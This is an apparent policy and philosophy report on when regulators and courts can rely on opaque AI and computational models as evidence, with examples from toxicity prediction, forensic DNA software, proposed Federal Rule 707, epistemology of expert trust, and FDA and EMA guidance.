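The best evidence on how often experts change a model's prediction is a study by Jayasekara and colleagues (2021) of 1,002 impurities that FDA had evaluated in drug applications between April 2017 and March 2019. Expert review overturned the models' default result for 261 impurities, or 26 per cent. It also resolved 91 per cent of the equivocal predictions and 75 per cent of those outside a model's domain. Primary aromatic amines and aldehydes had the highest rates of change, at 46 and 45 per cent. Experts overturned low-confidence predictions most often, which suggests that they could safely spend less time on the others.

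About four in five of the 261 changes made the result less alarming, and 15 per cent made it more alarming. The less alarming results may be correct, since an alert fragment is often harmless in a particular molecule. But the study did not compare the changes with new Ames tests, so it cannot show how many were correct.

Surveys of drug companies have compared predictions with test results. In a survey of eight companies published by Dobo and colleagues in 2012, 94 per cent of the impurities that software had cleared tested negative in the laboratory, and expert interpretation raised the figure to 99 per cent. The white paper *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* (2013) drew on surveys in the US and Europe. At every company surveyed, at least 78 per cent of the negative predictions from rule-based software alone were correct, and adding an expert or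 a second model often raised this above 90 per cent.

These results favour expert review, with some reservations. The companies supplied the data and judged their own experts. If only 6 per cent of the impurities were mutagenic, a program that cleared everything would also score 94 per cent. The 2013 surveys suggest that a second model may replace much of the expert review, though experts were still needed when the two models conflicted. These experts could also look up tested analogues and reason from known chemistry, which most reviewers of AI output cannot do.

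### Can software beat an animal test?

In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Thomas Hartung and two colleagues made a much larger claim in their *Toxicological Sciences* paper, *Machine learning of toxicological big data enables read-across structure activity relationships (RASAR) outperforming animal test reproducibility*. They had automated read-across, the practice of predicting a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals, which usually relies on expert judgement.

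The researchers began with the files that companies had submitted to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) on about 10,000 chemicals, and expanded the collection to more than 866,000 records of properties and hazards. To measure the similarity of two chemicals, the software divided the number of structural features they share by the number found in either. If one chemical has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 distinct features between them, so their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A simple version of the software predicted each hazard from similar chemicals with known results for that hazard. A "data fusion" version also used those chemicals' other properties.

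The paper reports a cross-validation test, in which the software trains on part of the data and predicts the rest. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions of harmful and harmless chemicals that the software classified correctly. The simple version scored 70 to 80 per cent, but only on chemicals that met certain constraints. The data-fusion version scored 80 to 95 per cent across nine hazards. When companies had repeated an animal test on the same chemical, the second result matched the first in 78 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the test. The averages that drew public attention were 87 per cent for the software and 81 per cent for repeat tests.

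Comparing a model with repeat animal tests is fairer than comparing it with perfection, because animal tests often disagree with each other. Luechtefeld and colleagues (2016) examined the rabbit eye test, in which technicians put a substance in a rabbit's eye and score the damage. A severe result was reproducible 73 per cent of the time, and one in ten chemicals that had caused severe irritation came out as non-irritant when retested. Karmaus and colleagues (2022) compiled studies of lethal doses in rats, covering up to 2,441 chemicals, and found that repeat studies put a chemical in the same hazard category only 60 per cent of the time on average. Cancer studies may agree even less often. Gottmann and colleagues (2001) compared 121 pairs of rodent studies and found that the two studies agreed on whether the chemical caused cancer 57 per cent of the time.

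This noise also limits any model's measured accuracy. Suppose each test has the same chance, p, of giving the correct classification, and that errors in different tests are independent. Two tests agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If that is 81 per cent, p is about 89 per cent. A perfect model checked against a single test would therefore appear to be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Software trained on many studies could quite plausibly predict a typical result better than one repeat study can. But "correct" here means the result that the animal test would usually give, which may not be what happens in people.

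The 2018 comparison also had weaknesses. The 87 per cent figure covered nine hazards, while the 81 per cent figure covered six tests. Cross-validation leaves a chemical out of the training data but may keep its close relatives in, so a high score does not show how well the software would perform on a very unusual molecule. In a 2019 letter to the same journal, *Oy Vey!*, Vinicius Alves, Alexander Tropsha and colleagues objected to the quality of the data and to how little outsiders could check. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung replied that the critics were judging a big-data method by the standards of traditional QSARs. A large dataset can compensate for random errors but not for errors that many records share, and it does not help a regulator who needs to know why a particular chemical received its label.

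Chemical regulators were interested but did not change their requirements. Mike Rasenberg of ECHA told *Nature* in 2018 that toxicology could not yet be done entirely by computer. EU chemicals law already allowed companies to use a QSAR in place of a test if the model was scientifically valid, the substance was within the model's domain, the result was adequate for classification and risk assessment, and the company documented the method. A high average score is only part of what makes a model scientifically valid.

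US agencies took a more useful step by organising a shared test. Mansouri and colleagues (2021) describe how an interagency group gathered data on the lethal doses of 11,992 chemicals and gave part of the data to 35 research groups, which submitted 139 models. The organisers evaluated the models on the data they had kept back, so developers could not evaluate their own models on it. The organisers then combined the models' predictions, counting each model only within its own applicability domain, and the combined predictions agreed well with the animal results.

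### DNA software in court

Judges review agencies' decisions and also decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. In US federal courts, they mainly apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony is more likely than not to help the jury, to rest on sufficient facts, and to come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Much of this derives from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. Their experts relied partly on a structure-activity argument, that Bendectin's structure was similar to that of substances known to cause birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, its error rate, any peer review, the standards that control its use, and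 whether other scientists accept it. An appeals court then excluded the families' evidence.

Courts applied these ideas to software when police laboratories began to analyse samples containing several people's DNA. The signals in a mixture overlap, and faint ones may disappear, so an analyst often cannot tell which belong to whom. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele model many possible combinations and report a likelihood ratio:

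LR = probability of the data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person did

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. The odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1.

Different DNA programs can give different answers. In the New York murder case against Nick Hillary, TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match, but STRmix strongly supported one. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the software for its own conditions, and the court acquitted Hillary. The same year, a council of scientists advising President Obama judged such programs valid only within limits, which were in effect an applicability domain. For mixtures of three people, it wanted the person of interest to have contributed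 at least 20 per cent of the DNA.

Defence lawyers also wanted the source code. Developers replied that it was a trade secret and that validation studies already showed the programs worked. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its program, FST, to the defence. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes discarded data, which its documentation did not mention. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of TrueAllele to give a murder defendant's experts access to its roughly 170,000 lines of code under a protective order.

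Tests on known mixtures show how often a program goes wrong under the conditions tested, while inspecting the code may reveal a fault that appears only under other conditions. Under OECD's approach to commercial toxicity models, assessors may accept a program they can run but whose code they cannot read. This works better for a regulator than for a defendant, because a regulator can run the program thousands of times and ask the company for a laboratory test, while a defendant may have one ambiguous sample and a small budget. Even so, most US courts have admitted DNA software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in 2024 that there was still too little public data to assess the software's reliability independently.

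### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to a human expert who uses a program. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the output through someone who knows nothing about how the program works, such as a technician who pressed a button. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's extreme example that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

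The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposal, a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek comments, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

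Supporters argue that without the rule, a party could avoid scrutiny by not calling an expert to testify. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this is already happening, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports similar warnings from civil and criminal litigators, who said that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

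The Justice Department argued that existing rules already cover the evidence and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". In the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness reported searching for cases in which a party offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none. That weakens the case for urgency, but only for generative AI, and unchallenged evidence may never appear in a published ruling.

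Many critics objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence," taken literally, includes a computer printout. Trial lawyers feared that opponents would use the rule against location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried about cost, because only well-funded parties can readily hire someone to examine a complex AI system. Makers of proprietary tools may also refuse to reveal the training data and error rates that a judge would want to see.

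Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Some thought so, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could establish a program's reliability without one. Under the committee's revised draft, which appears in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft now refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and requires advance notice to the other side.

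In its draft notes, the committee advises judges to ask questions that would mostly suit drug regulators too: whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, although an expert may overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate. The committee was still uneasy about admitting such output without an expert at trial, because the other side cannot cross-examine a program.

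Bellin would instead address this difficulty with the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes second-hand statements because the jury cannot hear their source questioned. The committee thinks that rule probably does not apply to AI, because its remedy is cross-examination and AI cannot be cross-examined.

As of late 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. In May the committee decided to consult technical experts before any new round of comments. At the meeting in Boston on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May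 that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

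## When is it reasonable to rely on a model that no one can fully inspect?

Judges and drug reviewers must decide whether to believe results they could not have reached themselves. Philosophers have written about this problem for decades, first with human experts and later with computers. Their positions lead to different conclusions about whether to rely on a model's prediction that a new compound will not harm the liver.

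### Depending on other people's evidence

People believe many things for which they hold no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such a belief can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. The believer's reasons concern the expert's training and inquiries, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim. Hardwig also argued that a person who refused to rely on experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

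Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Scientists also seldom repeat each other's experiments unless a result is important and something about it seems "fishy".

Hardwig's argument requires that a chain of people who rely on one another end with someone who has the evidence. For a rat study, the FDA reviewer relies on the study director, who relies on the pathologist, who has looked at the livers. For the model's prediction, the reviewer relies on the company's toxicologist, who relies on the developers, who know how often the model was right about other drugs. Nobody in this second chain has seen what the compound does to a liver. The developers' evidence supports only the weaker claim that compounds with such a score have usually turned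 out to be harmless.

Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, acts in bad faith or gives in to pressure from colleagues. A model has no motives, although its developer does. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) sees this lack of motives as a problem. Human experts cannot fully explain their reasoning either, but colleagues can question them, and experts who mislead others can lose their reputation or job. An AI agent has nothing to lose, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached its result.

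Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, argue for a stronger kind of deference, in which an authority's judgement replaces a layperson's own reasons on a question rather than being added to them. The usual argument concerns error rates. Suppose a model classifies 80 per cent of compounds correctly and a toxicologist working alone manages 65 per cent. If the toxicologist overruled the model whenever their answers differed, the final answers would be right only 65 per cent of the time.

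The toxicologist's opinion is still useful because, on the same figures, the model is right 88 per cent of the time when the two agree and 68 per cent of the time when they disagree. A toxicologist who set aside all personal judgement could not tell which predictions were doubtful and should be sent by a regulator for laboratory tests. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the replacement view, objects that people who have given up their own reasons cannot recognise an outrageous mistake. Lackey would treat experts as advisers. That suits a toxicity review better, because a reviewer may know that one part of the molecule turns into a reactive product in the liver, and should not ignore this just because the model is more accurate on average.

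### Choosing between sources

A layperson often has to choose between experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can help: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. It also distinguishes actual experts from people who only have a reputation for expertise.

Arguments are a weak guide for someone who cannot assess them. Goldman accepts that a speaker who answers every objection may well know more than an opponent who answers none, but warns that quickness and polish can come from coaching. This warning applies even more to fluent language models.

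Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reviewer can reasonably ask who chose the test compounds for a model and who paid for the validation.

Agreement counts only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a ratio. Suppose one source has already cleared a compound, and a second source clears it too. The weight of the second opinion is

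P(second source clears it, if it is harmless) / P(second source clears it, if it is harmful)

where both probabilities apply only to compounds that the first source has cleared. Suppose the second source is another model trained on much the same drugs, and it clears 95 per cent of the harmless compounds and 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The ratio is 1.06, so its agreement is worth almost nothing. A cell test that clears 95 per cent of the harmless compounds and 10 per cent of the harmful ones has a ratio of 9.5. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add no weight, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a reviewer would need some reason to think that the second model's agreement carries information, and similar training data are a reason to doubt it.

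Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust, because claims that only an expert can judge today may become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. A laboratory can check a model's prediction of an Ames test result within days, but checking a prediction of liver injury may take years and thousands of patients. The model's record will also be lopsided, because companies drop many of the compounds it flags, so nobody learns whether those warnings were right.

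*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that novices who try to settle such disputes will not reliably reach better justified judgements. A drug regulator is better placed than Goldman's novice because it employs toxicologists, can demand the validation data, and can ask for an experiment instead of picking a side.

### What makes a computation opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) contains the definition of epistemic opacity that most later writers use. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time every part of it that matters for knowing the result. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know all of those parts. Humphreys argued that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the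 computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, divide the difficulty of inspecting a model into two problems. A person may lack access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all with human abilities in a human lifetime. Anyone can survey Könemann's formula for fish, which takes one multiplication and one subtraction. A large neural network may perform millions of operations on a single molecule. A computer could record them all, but no toxicologist could go through the record or explain how a particular multiplication relates to the liver.

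Secrecy is a separate obstacle from essential opacity. A regulator can remove secrecy by ordering disclosure, as the New Jersey court did with TrueAllele's code. Full disclosure helps outsiders look for faults, but the model remains essentially opaque, so they still cannot check a prediction by following the reasoning behind it.

Humphreys wrote that some fields of science now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". Computers are certainly superior at arithmetic, but whether a particular model is superior at predicting liver injury depends on how its predictions compare with what happens to patients.

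### Trusting a process for its record

Durán and Formanek accept that people cannot survey these computations, and look elsewhere for reasons to trust them. They adapt Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso may be luck if the machine is unreliable, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result that comes from a reliable computer simulation. Unlike ordinary reliabilism, it also requires that researchers be able to give reasons for thinking their methods reliable.

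Reasons to rely on a model that no one can fully inspect can come from four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. "Verification" here means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, which is narrower than independently verifying a finding. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself, and admit that they cannot measure how much reliability each source provides.

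Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One tracked individual people and the other tracked populations connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second put the share of people infected 5 to 10 per cent higher. Because the two programs had different structures, Durán and Formanek take the agreement on timing as a reason to believe it. Agreement between two liver models that learned from the same drug labels is less reassuring.

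Durán later extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. Durán contrasts it with transparency-based approaches, which try to justify a result by showing how the algorithm computed it. The revised draft of Rule 707 is closer to the theory, since it makes an exception for convincing validation tests.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of this but find two gaps. One is that the theory assigns reliability to the computation, although whether a belief is sound also depends on the person reading the output. Their example is a robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A new user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Similarly, the developer of a model that reports "no liver concern" knows that the training labels mostly ignore dose, but a busy reviewer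 may read the phrase as covering any dose.

The second gap is that the theory sets no standard for how often a process has to be right. DeepDILI was right about most of the later drugs in its test, but few people would want to join a drug trial on that basis. Schmidt and Blatt argue that higher moral stakes require both a higher success rate and better reasons for trusting the system. They also think that most users need independent certifiers, because few can assess a system themselves. The certifiers would need a description of the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and the steps they have taken to reduce those problems.

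### A record holds only for similar cases

The main weakness of any argument from a track record is that it depends on the new case being similar to past ones. Durán and Formanek say a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, but they acknowledge that a method with a good history in one domain may fail in another. Someone therefore has to decide whether the new case is similar enough, and they cannot determine this from the record.

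Modellers usually judge how similar chemicals are by their structure, but chemicals with similar structures can differ in toxicity. The diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn from the US market in 2000 after causing liver failure, while pioglitazone, a close chemical relative, remains in use with a much lower risk. A model could therefore have an excellent record on similar compounds and still be wrong about the next one. DeepDILI's weak results on the newest drugs are a milder example of the same problem.

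A general reputation is an even weaker guide. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3 predicted the overall shape of the receptors accurately, but it often put the drug-like molecule in the wrong position. A company that wants to know how its compound fits a receptor needs that position to be right, and the prize is not evidence that it is.

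Benchmark scores are more specific than a reputation, but a high average can hide a group of cases in which the model does badly. Suppose a developer tests a toxicity model on 1,000 compounds. The model correctly classifies 95 per cent of the 900 that belong to familiar chemical families, but only 45 per cent of the 100 unusual ones, which is worse than a coin toss. Its overall score is still 90 per cent. Drug companies look for new molecules that they can patent, so the compound in an application may well belong to the unusual group.

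A model can also score well on one question and be dangerous when used to answer another. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The network predicted well who would die under the usual treatment, but a doctor who used it to decide who needed less treatment would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would contain the same pattern. The reviewer has to compare the question the benchmark tested with the question in the application, as FDA's concept of context of use requires.

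### Do regulators need an explanation?

Caruana's group chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. The philosopher Alex John London objects to making this a general rule, arguing that medicine already relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before scientists understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps.

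London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other operations, because their theory of breast cancer implied that it would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If an opaque model diagnoses patients more accurately than a simple one, choosing the simple one means some patients get a worse diagnosis. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

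This is a strong argument for testing but a weaker one for relying on an untested prediction. Doctors accepted aspirin and lithium because of their effects on patients, and a drug with an unknown mechanism can still pass a randomised trial. With the liver model, a regulator would have to accept a prediction in place of an experiment. London's examples would support doing so if developers had shown, on compounds like this one, that the model's predictions match what later happens in people. The examples better fit an opaque model that scores tissue slides, since pathologists can score the same slides and compare the results.

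Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a model's accuracy in a test does not guarantee that it benefits patients. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and a more accurate one does not help patients if clinicians misread or ignore it. Regulatory reviewers could also misread or ignore a model they cannot interpret. If a reviewer can see that a model cleared a compound because it resembles three particular drugs, the reviewer can look up those drugs and may find that patients took them at far lower doses.

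Developers can also add an explanation afterwards, for instance by building a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case in question, or by marking the parts of a molecule that most affected the score. The Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes critics' point that these explanations only approximate what the model does, but maintains that they can still improve users' understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. For drug regulation, the legal commentary *AI in drug discovery* (Copo, 2025) notes that such tools may highlight correlations but rarely show a cause. A highlighted fragment is best treated as a suggestion about what to test.

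The two sides of the debate over compulsory explainability disagree less than it may seem. Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against it in medical AI and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against every unexplained tool. Copo suggests that the explanation a regulator demands could depend on how risky the use is.

Even when a model is accurate, regulators may owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. A volunteer who suffers liver failure in a trial can fairly ask why the investigators thought the dose was safe. A company whose drug the agency rejects needs to know the grounds in order to contest them. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that a good record can always substitute for an explanation, and think some sensitive uses may morally require one.

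A regulator can give some reasons for relying on an opaque model. It can say which compounds the developers tested, how often the model was wrong, why this compound seemed similar, and what other evidence agreed. These reasons are more useful to a trial volunteer than a list of network weights. They would not satisfy someone who objects that their case was unusual, because they describe the model's average performance. An independent test of the compound addresses both this objection and the doubt about whether the compound is similar enough to those already tested.

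### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can afford an independent test of every finding. Hardwig's remark that scientists repeat experiments only when they are important and fishy suggests what to weigh, and a short calculation makes it more precise. Let

- p be the chance that the finding is wrong
- d the chance that the check catches the error, if there is one
- L the loss if a wrong finding stands
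- f the chance that the check wrongly rejects a sound finding
- K the loss from rejecting a sound finding
- c the cost of the check.

Without a check, the average loss is p·L. With one, the regulator and company pay c, still suffer p·(1−d)·L from the errors that slip through, and lose (1−p)·f·K from sound findings that the check rejects. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net benefit of checking:

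p·d·L − (1−p)·f·K − c

The check is worth making if its net benefit is above zero. Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.5, L = 1,000, f = 0.05, K = 100 and c = 10, in whatever units the agency uses for harm and cost. The check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. Wrong rejections cause an average loss of 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.75, and the check costs 10, so the net benefit is 10.25.

If d falls to 0.1, the check prevents a loss of only 5, and the result is 5 − 4.75 − 10 = −9.75, so the check loses money. A value of d this low might describe a reviewer who reads the model's report and signs it without any other evidence about the compound.

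The regulator should still look for a better check before accepting the finding, because the average loss from leaving it unchecked is 50. A cell test that cost 25 instead of 10 but caught 90 per cent of errors, with the same rate of wrong rejections, would have a net benefit of 45 − 4.75 − 25 = 15.25. This is the highest of the three, even though the test costs the most. The table also shows the result if the loss from a wrong finding were ten times as large, and the chance that a finding that passes the check is still wrong.

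| Check | d | c | Net benefit, L = 1,000 | Net benefit, L = 10,000 | Chance of error after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Weak review | 0.1 | 10 | −9.75 | 35.25 | 4.7% |
| Better review | 0.5 | 10 | 10.25 | 235.25 | 2.7% |
| Cell test | 0.9 | 25 | 15.25 | 420.25 | 0.6% |

With the higher stakes, even the weak review satisfies the rule, but the cell test is worth almost twelve times as much. A finding that has passed the weak review is nearly as likely to be wrong as one that nobody has looked at. The agency should compare the available checks and choose the one with the highest net benefit, instead of stopping at one that merely satisfies the rule.

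The philosophical arguments bear mainly on p, the chance that the model is wrong, and d, the chance that review catches the error. A good record on similar compounds lowers p, while a famous name or a high benchmark score from a different task should hardly change it. Goldman's point about independence concerns d, because a second model that repeats the first one's mistakes will catch few errors, however accurate it is overall. Regulators can measure d by giving reviewers cases with known errors, and should not assume that it is high because the reviewers are experts.

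### What the calculation leaves out

Often nobody knows p, especially for a new kind of molecule. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, with the other numbers as in the first example. If it is 1 per cent, the check wastes 9.95. If it is 20 per cent, skipping the check forgoes a benefit of 86. Because the second loss is much larger, checking is the safer choice. The regulator also learns something about p for the next application, a benefit the formula does not count. Checking even a sample of findings can provide an estimate of p.

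The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A company pays for the check and gains from a fast approval, while patients suffer most of the harm from a wrong finding. If the company expects to bear only 200 of the 1,000 in losses, the first check is worth 5 − 4.75 − 10 = −9.75 to the company, and it will skip a check that is worth 10.25 to everyone together. This is a reason for the regulator to make the decision and count the whole loss.

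The calculation also leaves out fairness. Copo notes that clinical trials and genetic studies have included too few people of African, Asian, Indigenous and Latin American descent, so models trained on them may work less well for these groups. An average error rate of 5 per cent could mean 4 per cent for most patients and 24 per cent for a group that makes up one in twenty of them. The regulator could reasonably require a separate check for that group, even if the average looked acceptable and the rule did not justify the extra check.

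Checks also change how people behave. A company that knows nobody will look may take less care with its data, as IBT did. If dropping the weak review raised the share of wrong findings from 5 to 7 per cent, the average loss would be 70, compared with 59.75 with the review in place. A check that fails the rule when this effect is ignored can therefore still be worth keeping. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, though, and an agency that invoked it for every check could justify any amount of paperwork.

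## What do drug and chemical regulators now require of AI evidence?

Regulators have so far published more advice than law on AI evidence. They ask for more proof when an error could do serious harm and when the company relies heavily on the model. Companies may propose another way to show that a finding is sound, but they have a strong reason to follow the advice because the agency that wrote it will also decide on their product.

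Many companies need to know what regulators expect. By December 2025, FDA's drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, mostly in oncology, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. The figure came from Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the centre before joining Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers.

### FDA's seven steps

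The most detailed advice is in FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. FDA asks companies to establish a model's credibility, which it defines as trust, based on collected evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. The agency divides this work into seven steps and drew some of the main ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

A company first states the question it wants to answer. In FDA's main example, an experimental medicine called Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so its question is which participants are at low risk.

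The company then defines the context of use. Here, the model will sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. The company must also say whether other information will help answer the question. For Drug A there is none, so the model's output alone determines which participants go home.

The third step is to assess model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and likelihood of harm from a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high regardless of the model's accuracy, which the company has to address in the remaining steps.

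In the fourth step, the company writes a plan for showing that the model is credible. FDA may ask for very little about a low-risk model. For a model like the one in the Drug A trial, FDA may want to know its inputs, outputs and architecture, the reason for choosing that type of model, where the training data came from, and how people labelled the data. If the developers started from a pre-trained model, FDA also wants to know what data went into that model.

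The test data should be independent of the data the developers used to build the model. FDA suggests taking them from a different clinical trial or health-care system, and expects the company to justify any overlap. The test cases should also resemble the cases the model will be used on. If a person will work with the model, the company should measure how well the two perform together. A company whose pathologists use software to score liver slides would have to test both the software alone and pathologists using it.

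FDA also asks for a confidence interval around every performance estimate, which matters a great deal when the harmful event is rare. Suppose the Drug A model labels 60 people in an independent trial as low-risk and none of them has the reaction. If the true rate among such people were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no reactions would still be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. The test cannot confidently rule out a rate just under 5 per cent, which is probably too high to justify sending people home. With 300 people and no reactions, it could rule out rates above about 1 per cent.

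The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results and any departures from the plan. The company and FDA discuss whether to submit this report or keep it at the company for inspectors. In the last step, they judge whether the model is good enough for its context of use. If it is not, the company can bring in other evidence, test the model more rigorously or add development data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use.

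### How a second source of information lowers model risk

In FDA's other example, Drug B, image software checks the fill level of every vial, and staff separately measure a sample from each batch. The decision consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the staff measurements make the model influence low and the model risk medium. The manufacturer can expect to meet less stringent performance criteria, and to describe them in less detail, than if the software alone decided which vials to sell.

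A company cannot lower the decision consequence by changing how it uses the model, because FDA assesses the harm from a wrong decision without regard to the model. Once the company has chosen its question, it can lower the model risk only by relying on the model less. In the Drug A trial, investigators might take blood a few hours after the dose and keep anyone with an abnormal result in hospital. If the test reliably warned of the reaction early, the model would no longer be the only safeguard.

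The effect of a second source should depend on how many of the model's errors it would catch. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from a large batch. If 10 per cent of the vials are underfilled, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent are, it is 39 per cent. Sampling therefore guards well against a fault that affects the whole production line but poorly against scattered errors, which a check of every vial is meant to find. FDA's "low influence" rating does not distinguish between these cases.

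If a company submits the liver toxicity prediction with a rat study, the model's influence is lower than if it submits the prediction alone. But animal studies miss so much liver toxicity that a rat study finding none is a weak reason to ask for less evidence about the model.

### Frozen models in Europe

In September 2024 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper uses "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect a regulator's decision. The 2023 draft had used "high risk" for both. According to LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), EMA changed the wording to avoid confusion with high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act.

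The company that runs the trial, applies for approval or makes the drug is responsible for ensuring that every model, dataset and processing step is fit for purpose. EMA warns that this may require more than is usual in data science. If a model used in a trial could have a high impact or put patients at high risk, and EMA has not qualified it for that use, regulators and inspectors may ask for its full architecture, development logs, training data and a description of the data processing.

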